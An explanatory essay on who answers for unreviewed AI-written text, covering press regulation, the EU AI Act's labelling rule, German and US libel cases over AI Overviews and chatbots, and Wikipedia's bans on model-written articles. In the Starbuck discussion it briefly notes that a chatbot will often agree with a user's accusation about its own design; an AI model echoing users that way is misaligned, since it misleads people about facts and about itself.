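# Editorial accountability when no human reviews published text

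## What editors do, and what changes when software writes the answer

Editorial oversight is how a publisher takes responsibility for a text. People decide whether to publish it, check it, and deal with any errors found later. Newspapers and edited websites employ people to do this. Wikipedia leaves it to any volunteer who chooses to help, and keeps earlier versions of each article public.

Generative assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot use a language model to write an answer to each request. Their answers are unreviewed text, meaning that nobody examined the substance before a reader saw it. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, are also unreviewed, as are the pages of some reference sites. No staff could read all this text in advance. Google reports more than 2 billion users for AI Overviews alone, according to *Measuring Google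 AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

### Accountability, and an article nobody could verify

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional body, or even a single journalist. Writers on government use "accountability" for almost anything good in an institution, and Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to test. Writers on AI have since adopted his definition.

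Bovens had European Union institutions in mind, but the definition fits a newspaper well. On 25 May 2025 the website of the Telegraph, a British daily, ran an article about a named couple who earned £345,000 a year and could not take five holidays now that private school fees had risen. Some readers doubted the article, and one of them, Ian Fraser, did not believe the family existed and complained to the Independent Press Standards Organisation, a British press regulator. He had traced the family photographs, dated 2012 and 2014, to picture agencies and had found no record of the family online. He also doubted that people on that income would balk at paying their gardener another £15 a year.

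According to IPSO's *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026), the Telegraph, the actor in Bovens's scheme, took the article down after seven hours. On 18 June it apologised, admitted that the pictures were stock images and that it could not verify the details, and denied that AI had produced the story. The regulator, as the forum, asked how the piece had got onto the site. The Telegraph declined to say because its internal investigations were confidential. The regulator's committee judged the case anyway and found a serious failure to take care, because the newspaper had offered no evidence of adequate checks before publication. It ordered the Telegraph to publish the ruling and to link to it from the top half of its homepage for 24 hours.

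This sanction was mild and came some nine months after the complaint, and readers still do not know where the family came from. But the newspaper's silence did not protect it, which shows why the last element in the definition, the possibility of consequences, is useful. Bovens did not require that a forum actually punish anyone, or even that it have formal powers to do so. An ombudsman's report or an uncomfortable session in front of television cameras is enough. For a related reason, he refused to count transparency as accountability. An organisation can publish a great deal about itself, including a standing notice that its chatbot may make mistakes, without having to answer anyone's questions.

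A user who asks a chatbot whether it is sure of an answer may get a good reply, but that reply is not an account in this sense, because the model faces no consequences. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the definition to AI by putting the forum's questions to a "responsible party", the people who develop or operate the system, and concludes that neither market pressure nor law reliably makes them answer. That party can also be hard to identify, since a wrong answer may come partly from the company that trained the model, another business that wrote its instructions, and the website it drew on. Bovens calls this general difficulty the problem of many hands. Courts and regulators often get round it by holding the organisation as a whole to account.

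### Six editorial functions

Editing covers six separate jobs, or editorial functions, which a newsroom tends to bundle together and a wiki spreads out:

- Taking responsibility: the Telegraph answered to the regulator for the article, whoever wrote it.
- Checking: an editor rings the couple before the story runs.
- Sourcing: a Wikipedia sentence about a town's population carries a footnote to the census.
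- Recording: the history page of a Wikipedia article lists each change, with its date and the account that made it.
- Hearing complaints: Fraser wrote in about the photographs, and somebody had to reply.
- Correcting: the Telegraph put its apology in a corrections column with a permanent link from the homepage.

These jobs depend on one another. IPSO found that no correction could repair the Telegraph's article, because the newspaper had not checked it and could not tell which details were false. The exceptions were the photographs and the gardener's pay. The Telegraph could attribute the mistake about pay to a subediting error only because it knew what the interviewee had told the journalist. A publisher that has neither sources nor earlier versions of a text cannot compare them with what it published.

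### How an assistant composes an answer

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The company running the service puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users seldom see, before the user's question. Many assistants also perform retrieval, which means they search the web or a collection of documents and pass what they find to the model before it writes. In sampling, the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so it usually, but not always, chooses a likely one.

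Two people who type the same question can therefore get different texts, and not only by chance. Chatbots can draw on a user's past conversations, as *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes, so the model may start from different material for each person. The sources retrieved can also vary. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 100 queries twice under the same conditions and compared the two lists of sources by Jaccard similarity, the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on either. Ordinary Google results varied least, scoring 0.78, followed by AI Overviews at 0.66 (about seven sources in common between two lists of nine) and Google's Gemini model at 0.46.

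Grossman and colleagues made trivial edits to queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", and found that Overviews with more similar sources tended to have more similar text (a correlation of 0.62). But similar wording does not guarantee similar sources. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on the discussion site Reddit, found that identical queries often returned similar answers with substantially different sources. Location seems to matter less. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found no significant difference between five US cities for searches on pregnancy and baby care, although Google commonly reworded its Overviews even for identical searches.

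Operators can make the software always choose the most probable token by setting the "temperature", which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero. Its answers to the same question still vary, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the server is. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. The order can change the total because computers round as they add. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A small discrepancy can change which of two nearly equal tokens the software chooses, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Engineers can make answers repeatable by fixing the order of addition whatever the load, though this slows the software. Even then, two people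 would get the same answer only if their instructions, stored memories and retrieved pages also matched.

### Three kinds of unreviewed text

An answer written in a private chat usually has one reader, who is the only person in a position to notice an error and who often asked because they did not know the answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to something checkable. Users asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7 per cent of those replies. The figure omits people who read the answer and left, as well as any checking done outside the chat, so the true rate of checking could be higher or lower. It also counts attempts to check, whether or not they found an error.

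Those users had little to check the answers against. Almost 32 per cent of the answers referred to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33 per cent contained a written-out web address, though the saved records may have lost some links that users saw on screen. Each answer has one reader, and if that person misses an error, no other reader will find it later. If the company discovers the error, it has no page on which to publish a correction.

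A search summary has many readers, most of whom did not ask for a machine's answer. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua that was due later that night. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner. Only one of its several cited sources, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, supported this. Many readers could have spotted the error, but they cannot see one another's screens, and a searcher who returns to complain may find different text. Links to sources help only to some extent. Xu and colleagues split Overviews from spring 2026 into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11 per cent of them, though in most of these cases the text they could retrieve did not address the claim rather than contradicting it.

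A fixed public page written by a model comes closest to ordinary publishing. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that its own model edits, consists of such pages. Earlier, the technology news site CNET published machine-written articles and, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), eventually corrected more than half of them. It put a warning on the articles while it reviewed them. CNET had assured readers that a human editor checked each article before publication. If so, the editors missed many errors. But each article stayed at one address, where outsiders could find the same sentence, object to it, and later see the warning.

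All three kinds lack checking by definition. They differ in the other five functions.

| Editorial function | Private answer | Search summary | Fixed page written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking responsibility | A company's name, no editor | A company's name, no editor | The site's owner, sometimes an editor |
| Sourcing | Links in some answers | Links as a standard feature | Footnotes, if the site supplies them |
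| Recording | The user's own chat history | No public record of past wordings | A public history, if the site keeps one |
| Hearing complaints | One user, who may not know there is anything to report | Many readers, who may each have seen a different text | Any reader can point to the same sentence |
| Correcting | No page for a notice | Later searchers may get a better text; earlier ones hear nothing | A notice on the page itself |

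Newsrooms are beginning to combine human editing with software-written text. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals about tools that rewrite one report for different audiences, varying its length, language and emphasis. An editor may approve the original without ever seeing the rewritten versions, any of which can omit a qualification or a fact. The journalists remain formally responsible for every version, and EU law relies on this kind of editorial responsibility when it exempts some AI-written text from labelling.

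### The press as it performs

Newspapers do not always live up to their codes of practice, so it would be unfair to measure assistants against those codes. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer, both of which employed editors, printed a summer reading list on which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. The Sun-Times's owner told readers, in a statement that CBS News reported, that a freelancer had used AI to write the list. It came in a supplement licensed from King Features, a syndication company. A spokesman for the owner told the news site 404 Media, in remarks that Simon Willison (2025) quotes, that nobody there had reviewed the section because everyone assumed that the supplier had an editorial process.

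Requiring a person to review text does not guarantee a careful review. The four Norwegian newsrooms in *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) all require a person to approve AI-generated content before publication, yet managers at two of them said that their organisations would have to tolerate more mistakes. Reviewers for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) checked 100 published newspaper articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one fabricated quote, wrong statistic or similar invention in 41 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. The samples are small and detectors make mistakes, but the gap is wide. Wikis also fall short, because a rule that claims need sources does not ensure that every sentence has one.

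When checking fails, the press still has other means of accountability. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica ran a story with quotations that an AI tool had made up, although its written policy forbade such material. Two days later the editor-in-chief replaced the story with a retraction. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) identified the fault, called it a serious failure and reported that a review of recent work had found nothing else. The site then dismissed the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Although the policy had not prevented the error, the editor could judge the story against it.

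GMU CARE's *Essential or Familiar?* (2026), a policy brief from George Mason University, uses the reading list to separate principles from mechanisms. A principle is what an institution is trying to protect, in this case that someone answers for whether the claims are true. A mechanism is the practice it happens to use, such as an editor reading the copy. On this view, the list failed because no human was accountable for verifying it, and a ban on AI would preserve a familiar mechanism without protecting the principle. This slightly understates the software's role. The Sun-Times had long accepted such supplements without reading them, presumably without printing lists of imaginary books, because a writer who recommends a novel has normally at least come across it. The lack of review became a serious problem once software could easily invent plausible books.

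The distinction is still useful because it leaves room for mechanisms other than the editor. The brief proposes making a named human accountable for the accuracy of every published claim. That suits a publishing outlet, but when an assistant writes a text in seconds for one person, there is nobody to name unless one person is to be accountable for millions of answers. Bovens is less demanding here, since he allows the actor to be an organisation that gives its account afterwards. He is stricter in requiring that the forum can ask questions and that the actor can face consequences, whereas GMU CARE leaves enforcement to a future brief. The forum must also know what the text contained. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, accordingly includes traceability in its definition of accountability, meaning a record of how an output was produced and how people used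 it. The only copy of a private answer outside the company may be in the user's chat history.

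## Deciding who is responsible for the text

An edited publication settles who is responsible for a text before anyone complains about it. In libel law, the company that publishes a newspaper is generally liable for everything in it, including readers' letters and quotations from other people, so someone who sues does not have to find out which employee inserted the offending sentence. American courts make an exception when the paper ran a story from a reputable news agency and had no reason to doubt it.

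Some countries also require an individual's name. A German news website must name a person responsible for its journalistic content, who must live in Germany and must not have immunity from prosecution. In the nineteenth century, German newspapers that expected trouble with the authorities would hire a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", who had little say in what the paper printed. His main duty was to lend his name to the paper and sit in prison if necessary.

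Readers in Britain can complain without a lawyer to two press regulators, IPSO, which ruled on the Telegraph's unverifiable family, and the smaller Impress, whose members are mostly independent local and online publishers. Both can order a correction and decide where it goes. Impress can also direct a publisher to apologise, which IPSO cannot do. IPSO can make a newspaper print its ruling and, after a separate investigation into serious and systemic failings, fine a member up to £1 million. Both get their powers from agreements that publishers choose to sign. The Guardian, the Financial Times and the companies behind the large AI assistants have joined neither.

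### When EU law requires a label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required publishers to tell readers when AI wrote or altered a text on a matter of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This duty falls on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, has other duties. When a newspaper drafts articles with ChatGPT, the newspaper is the deployer and OpenAI is the provider.

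In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, the European Commission interprets the rule as covering published text that aims to convey knowledge, opinions or facts about something that merits public debate, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. A text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people could read it, at the same time or one after another, free or for a subscription. Messages to a small closed group and pages on a company's internal network do not count. A fantasy novel needs no label, but a newspaper that adds an AI summary to its own reporter's article about a town council must label the summary unless it qualifies for the exception.

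A publisher can leave off the label only if the text has had human review or editorial control, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control means that an editor-in-chief or similar has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance, and uses it in practice. A spell-check or a glance before clicking "approve" is not enough, and neither is having an editorial policy. Ars Technica, for example, published invented quotations despite having a policy against them.

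Automated review does not count as human review. The Commission gives the example of articles that one AI system writes and another edits, while a human editor checks the grammar. Some automated checkers may well catch more false statements than a hurried editor, so this part of the rule is easier to defend on grounds of accountability than of accuracy. An editor can explain to a regulator why she accepted a source, and can lose her job over it. If a program approves a false sentence, its operator has to explain a decision that no employee made.

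If software changes the substance of a text after the editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies and the text needs a label. This affects the rewriting tools that Yu and colleagues studied. A publisher could keep the exception by having someone review each rewritten version, as it can with an AI translation, but those reviews would take up much of the time the tool saves.

The second condition requires someone to hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. This can be an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. The Commission wants readers to be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them, for example from a website's legal notice, though a job title can replace a personal name. It also wants the condition to be consistent with the European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 law on media services. That Act defines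 editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of programmes or press publications, whether or not national law makes the person liable. The Commission reads the AI Act, by contrast, as requiring legal responsibility. Someone who met both definitions would decide what appears and be legally responsible for it, whereas the sitting editor was only legally responsible.

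Breaking the rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the supervising authority. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

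Once a publisher labels an article so that readers can see a machine wrote it, Article 50(4) does not require anybody to check the text or take editorial responsibility for it. A website can publish any number of unchecked articles on EU policy if it labels them this way.

### Private answers and search summaries

Most of what assistants write falls outside the labelling rule. The Commission's examples of text that needs no label include a chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see. A chatbot could give a million voters the same wrong polling date without publishing it in this sense, because each voter would receive the answer privately. The company must still make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine and mark the output in a machine-readable form, but these duties come from other parts of Article 50 and do not involve an editor.

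By contrast, the @grok account on the social network X posts public replies written by xAI's chatbot, Grok. A reply there about a political group's funding would seem to meet every part of the test.

Google's AI Overviews are harder to classify, and none of the Commission's examples for this rule is a search summary. Like chatbot answers, they vary from one request to the next. But anybody who types the same words can get a similar summary, and a text can count as published even if people read it one after another. Whether Overviews count may depend on whether readers must get identical wording or only the same claims. In a Munich case discussed below, searches on three days over three weeks produced different texts with much the same accusations. A court that focused on the claims could reasonably call that publishing. An Overview on a question that only one person ever asks looks more like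 a private chat.

Whether an AI Overview counts as published makes little difference to readers. If an Overview on a health question does count, it needs a visible label because no human has reviewed it, but Google already heads these summaries "AI Overview". Article 50(4) would still not require Google to name anyone responsible for the content. People and companies who say such text has harmed them have gone to court instead.

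### Whose statement is it?

Defamation law lets people sue over a false statement that damages their reputation, if it reached someone else. An AI company can first dispute that it made a statement at all. Search engines have long had some protection on this ground, because they point to pages that other people wrote.

German courts have been reluctant to extend that protection to false statements by AI. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a temporary order against xAI because the @grok account had falsely posted that the campaigning association Campact received government money. The order barred xAI from spreading the statement through that account, and no full judgment appears to have followed. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the court accepted the case because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association.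 Campact learned of the claim only because the exchange was public, according to the law firm's companion page, *Campact v. XAI*.

That same month a court in Frankfurt accepted that Google could be liable for a false Overview, though PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that it dismissed the case because the text, read as a whole, was not false. The fullest reasoning so far comes from a case in Munich. In January 2026 Google's search box was suggesting the word *Betrugsmasche* (scam) to people who typed in the name of a publishing house's online shop. Anyone who accepted the suggestion could get an Overview that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. One version added invoices for phone calls that never took place, an accusation that came from a law firm's article about another business. The publisher and its subsidiary sued, and on 28 May the regional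 court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 per violation. Vetrugno (2026) observes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court applied an unusual theory of liability to an ordinary falsehood.

The court treated the Overview as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure, including a section of advice to customers. It also linked the publisher to companies, though none of the cited pages made that connection. Google had introduced the feature and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the court held Google responsible for what they produced. German courts do not expect search engines to check pages before listing them, since the internet would be hard to use without search, but the judges pointed out that people can manage without Overviews.

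The court also considered who else the publisher could sue. The cited websites had never made the new claims. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publisher would have no remedy for a false statement that took some work to disprove. The court faced what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, and it held Google responsible.

Four days later a Berlin court reached a different result after a brand owner objected to Overviews that pointed shoppers to cheaper imitations of its perfumes. The court held that users would see the text as a way of presenting search results, not as Google's own advertising. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) treats the two rulings as rival views of what a search company does, and leans towards Berlin's. Another law firm's commentary, SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), argues that they do not necessarily conflict, which seems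 right. A trademark claim depends on whether Google was using the brand to promote its own goods or services, a question that does not arise in a libel case. Each statement in the Berlin case also had a link to a matching search result, whereas some of the Munich claims had no source. A summary that stays close to its sources may therefore be safer, though the Munich court also counted the rewording against Google.

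Google called the errors in the Munich case specific and narrow and said it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026). The injunction is provisional, and TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that a court must still examine the matter in full proceedings unless Google accepts the decision as final.

American companies can base the same argument on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. An AI company could argue that its model only "remixes" other people's material. An article in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, replies that this argument should fail if the false claim did not exist before the chatbot wrote it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people, too, speak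 by rearranging words they have met before. Volokh also objects, as quoted in Reason magazine, that immunity would leave the libelled person with no recourse against anyone, a worry the Munich judges shared.

Immunity looks weakest when the model invented the accusation. It may be stronger in the two lawsuits that *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) counts as the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts. The plaintiffs complain that AI summaries of published documents overstated the allegations in them, so at least part of each accusation came from someone other than the model.

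### Disclaimers and the user's prompt

AI assistants commonly carry a warning that they can make mistakes, and their makers argue that because of this warning, no sensible reader would take an answer as fact. The argument succeeded in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued after ChatGPT answered a journalist's question about a lawsuit by saying that Walters was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that the warnings meant no reasonable person could have understood the output as actual fact. A later Quinn Emanuel memorandum (2026) describes a narrower ground, that this particular user knew ChatGPT might fabricate information.

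The narrower version is easier to accept, because if a warning always protected the company, it could advertise its answers as useful and then tell a court that nobody should have believed them. Google's lawyers came close to this in Munich when they argued that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. LG München I replied that Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. It compared people who skim an Overview to people who read only a newspaper's front page. German courts can hold a paper liable for a headline that makes sense on its own, whatever the article inside adds. The judges also noted that the Overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so a warning that readers could not miss might still count in the company's favour.

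Volokh compares AI output with gossip. He argues that people know gossip is unreliable, but the law still recognises that it can do serious damage (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog, *AI liability in defamation Part 1*, 2025).

Disclaimers also came up in the case of Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who is suing Google. He alleges that between August and October 2025 its AI tools falsely said, among other things, that he had a criminal record and that several women had accused him of sexual assault. Google does not contend that any of this was true. It asked the court to dismiss the claim for lack of publication, malice and damage, and did not rely on Section 230. The Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Nobody had yet shown what the disclaimers said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw them. Delaware courts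 ask at this stage only whether a claim could possibly succeed, so Google can raise its disclaimers again once there is evidence.

Companies can also blame the prompt. Starbuck's evidence includes a supposed admission by Google's AI that it was deliberately biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that manipulative inputs had produced the admission. The judge let the allegation stand because the AI might conceivably have described its own design correctly. This was generous to Starbuck, since a chatbot has no special access to its makers' intentions and will often agree with a user's accusation. He will presumably need better evidence after discovery, the stage when each side must hand over documents.

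In the Munich case, the prompt helped the publisher. Google objected that the publisher had not specified which searches its claim covered. The court said the publisher did not need to, and added that Google's own software had proposed the search.

### Fault, and what a complaint changes

An American claimant usually has to show that the publisher was at fault. For a private person or company, this generally means proving negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters also failed to show fault. The Georgia court treated OpenAI's efforts to reduce fabrication as evidence against negligence, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this answer would probably be false.

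This defence is rather too easy to use for unreviewed text. To prove actual malice against an organisation, a claimant must show that the people there who were responsible for the publication acted with it. An editor has usually read a newspaper's story, but nobody at an AI company has read the answer, so a company that checks less leaves less evidence of what it knew.

A complaint can change that. Starbuck says he alerted Google in posts on X in 2023 and 2024, and that its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements he is suing over. Google objected that he had not said what the letters contained or shown that they reached the people responsible for the output. The Delaware Superior Court was not convinced that those people were all outside the legal department, and left the matter for discovery.

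Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have an easier path because it does not have to meet the malice standard for public figures and can quantify its losses. According to PPC Land, the company alleges that Google's AI invented a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general, and that customers cancelled contracts after finding this in their searches. The case began in March 2025, but much of the argument so far has been about which court should hear it. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had tried too late to move the case out of state court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the libel claim.

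A German court can order a company to stop repeating an unlawful statement without finding that anyone was at fault, so the Munich publisher did not have to prove what anyone at Google knew. By the time of the hearing, Google's Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. LG München I granted the injunction anyway, because Google had given no binding undertaking and could not rule out that the software would produce the old claims again. Much of the difference between the German and American results comes from this lack of a fault requirement, since the publisher got an order to stop, whereas Walters was seeking damages.

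The Munich judges did not decide whether Google must check an Overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained. But they rejected Google's view that it need act only on obvious violations. Google can compare a summary with the pages it cites without contacting anyone. Grünecker suggests that the duty to check may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship. It is also the most practical part of the ruling, because one employee can read a disputed answer and its sources in an afternoon.

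### Naming someone who can act

The Munich publisher had trouble finding that employee. Its lawyers sent Google a formal demand on 2 February 2026, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints at that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google wrote to ask for more information. The Overview was clearly Google's, but the lawyers could not tell who at the company had the power to change it.

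To make someone accountable for its text, a service should name the legal entity that accepts responsibility, the job title of the person who can correct or withdraw an answer, and an address for reaching that person. This goes a little beyond what the Commission expects of publishers that leave off the AI label, and a chatbot company could do the same for private answers.

Where one company runs a chatbot on another's model, the notice should also name the one that handles complaints. The company that offers the chatbot to the public is the natural choice, since users can seldom tell who trained the model. A German court took a similar view in May 2026, according to a summary by the law firm CMS. It held a business liable under unfair competition law for its chatbot's false statements about medical specialist titles, although the business had argued that it was not responsible for them.

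Whoever holds the post needs real authority over the output, or the service has only hired someone to take the blame. Starbuck says a Google employee contacted him the day he first complained publicly, in December 2023, and corresponded with him by email. In February, he says, she wrote that she had tried and failed to help him and had resigned the day before.

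## Checking text before readers see it

A person who has to answer for a text would rather find its mistakes before readers do. Newspapers rely on pre-publication review by an editor. A company whose software writes its text has more options. Its staff could read everything, a sample, or only the riskiest part. The company could also let volunteers vote on what appears, or use another model to check the text.

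### What reading everything would take

Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant writes 10 million answers a day and a reviewer needs three minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take 500,000 hours a day, or 62,500 people working eight hours every day. Reading a random sample of 10,000 answers, or 0.1 per cent, would take about 63 people.

The sample would measure the assistant's error rate quite well. If 2 per cent of answers contained a serious mistake, the reviewers' estimate would usually fall between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent. But they would see only about 200 of the day's 200,000 bad answers. They would also be slow to find rare but dangerous mistakes. A wrong dose that appears in one answer in a million would reach ten people a day, but would appear in the sample only about once every 100 days.

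Software could instead pick out the answers most likely to do harm, such as those about medicines or crimes allegedly committed by a named person. If it chose 1 per cent of answers, 625 people could read them all. They would catch at most half the mistakes, because they would read only 100,000 answers and 200,000 contain mistakes, but those might be the mistakes that matter most. However, someone asking about a medicine would have to wait for the reviewer, and three minutes is hardly enough to check the facts in a long answer. Review suits fixed pages better, since nobody is waiting for them and each page needs only one review, however many people later visit it.

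A publisher can sometimes check text without reading every page. In 2002, a program called rambot turned census data into short Wikipedia articles about American towns. Anyone who had checked the template and the data had good reason to trust the thousands of pages built from them. A language model writes each article from scratch, so finding one article correct gives a reviewer much less reason to trust the next.

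### Wikis that hold edits for approval

Most changes to Wikipedia appear immediately, and other volunteers undo the bad ones later. Some language editions use FlaggedRevs, an extension to the wiki software that immediately publishes only trusted contributors' edits. Edits by newcomers and people without accounts wait in a queue until a volunteer with reviewing rights approves, rewrites or rejects them. Meanwhile, readers see the last approved version. Each edition sets its own criteria for trust. The German Wikipedia automatically trusts contributors after 300 edits accompanied by at least 30 comments. *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) counts 25 Wikipedia editions that adopted the system.

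In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 of them, from a year before each edition switched the system on to a year after. They counted the edits volunteers rejected each month, and how many of those had been visible to readers, and looked for a sudden change when the system was switched on. Because the editions differ hugely in size, they expressed the changes in standard deviations, a measure of how much an edition's monthly figures normally vary.

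The number of rejected edits that readers could see fell immediately, by 1.8 standard deviations for people without accounts and by 1.3 for all contributors. This large drop is close to automatic, since an edit that a reviewer rejects in the queue never becomes visible. It is also weak evidence about accuracy. Tran and colleagues counted an edit as bad if somebody undid it, so an invented statistic that a reviewer approved and nobody later noticed would count as good.

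The study found no clear change in the share of edits that volunteers rejected, although some supporters of such systems expect contributors to take more care when they know someone will review their work. Critics fear that delays drive newcomers away, and the study found a little evidence of this. People without accounts made somewhat fewer edits. Among registered newcomers whose first edit never appeared, the share who returned within 60 days had been 67 per cent and fell by about 2 per cent. The 17 editions varied a good deal, so the study could have missed other moderate effects.

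Edits held for review are published only as quickly as reviewers can check them. The German Wikipedia had almost 20,000 people with reviewing rights, and the median wait for edits by people without accounts was two hours. The Russian edition had about 2,400 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, stopped new installations of the review system in April 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time they required.

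An AI-edited publication, a site with fixed pages that a model writes and revises, could hold the model's changes in the same way. Exempting contributors with a good record from review, which keeps the queue short, would be harder to copy. A person who has made 300 sound edits will probably make another. A model, however, may produce 300 good articles about rivers and then invent a source for one about a medieval bishop, and its error rate can change suddenly when the company installs a new version.

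### Wikipedia's rules on model-written text

In August 2025, volunteers on the English Wikipedia let administrators delete some machine-written articles without the usual seven-day discussion. Either of two signs is enough, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. One is wording left over from a chatbot's reply to its user, which anyone who read the text before posting it would have removed. The other is a source that does not exist or has nothing to do with the subject, such as a paper on a beetle cited in an article on computer science.

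Wikipedia editors adopted a speedy deletion rule for unreviewed AI-generated articles so that they could remove them faster. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* said that people can quickly generate a lot of bogus content, which is a problem if volunteers cannot delete it just as quickly. The rule targets the lack of review rather than the use of a model. According to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, it covers pages that only a model could plausibly have written and that apparently had no reasonable human review.

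On 20 March 2026 Wikipedia's volunteers went further, with a guideline that prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article content, because the resulting text often violates the encyclopedia's core policies. These require neutral writing and reliable sources, and forbid original research. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own prose, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They can also use one to translate articles from other Wikipedias, under separate rules. The vote was 40 to 2, according to the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age. Heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the German Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February with a majority of almost two-thirds.

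The English volunteers were also short of time. More and more reports to administrators concerned language models, and editors "were being overwhelmed", according to a quotation in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, describes a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist that wrote several articles in early March. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told Adair that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". Alex Lum, an administrator, told Information Age that he also worried about a feedback loop, because chatbots draw on Wikipedia and could repeat what another model had made up there.

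Volunteers cannot always tell who has broken the ban. Under the guideline, they should not punish anyone based on style alone, since some people write like language models. Lum said many volunteers treat em dashes as a giveaway, although Wikipedia's own style uses them. Since September 2026, the editing software has warned people who paste in text with hidden traces of a chatbot, but this mostly helps with those who did not know the rule or did not try to hide their chatbot use.

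Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets volunteers remove a series of edits without reviewing each one if the editor has a history of using AI and has, for example, been blocked for it. Anyone can restore a passage, but they must first compare it with its sources and take responsibility for it. Some accurate paragraphs will be lost, but it seems fair to leave the checking to whoever wants to keep the text, because a model can write a passage much faster than a volunteer can verify it.

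According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, staff at Wiki Education, a charity that trains new contributors, spot-checked newcomers' edits, mainly to make sure the citations were real. But checking that a citation is real is not enough, because the charity has warned that chatbot text often isn't supported by the sources it cites.

### Notes that models draft and people vote on

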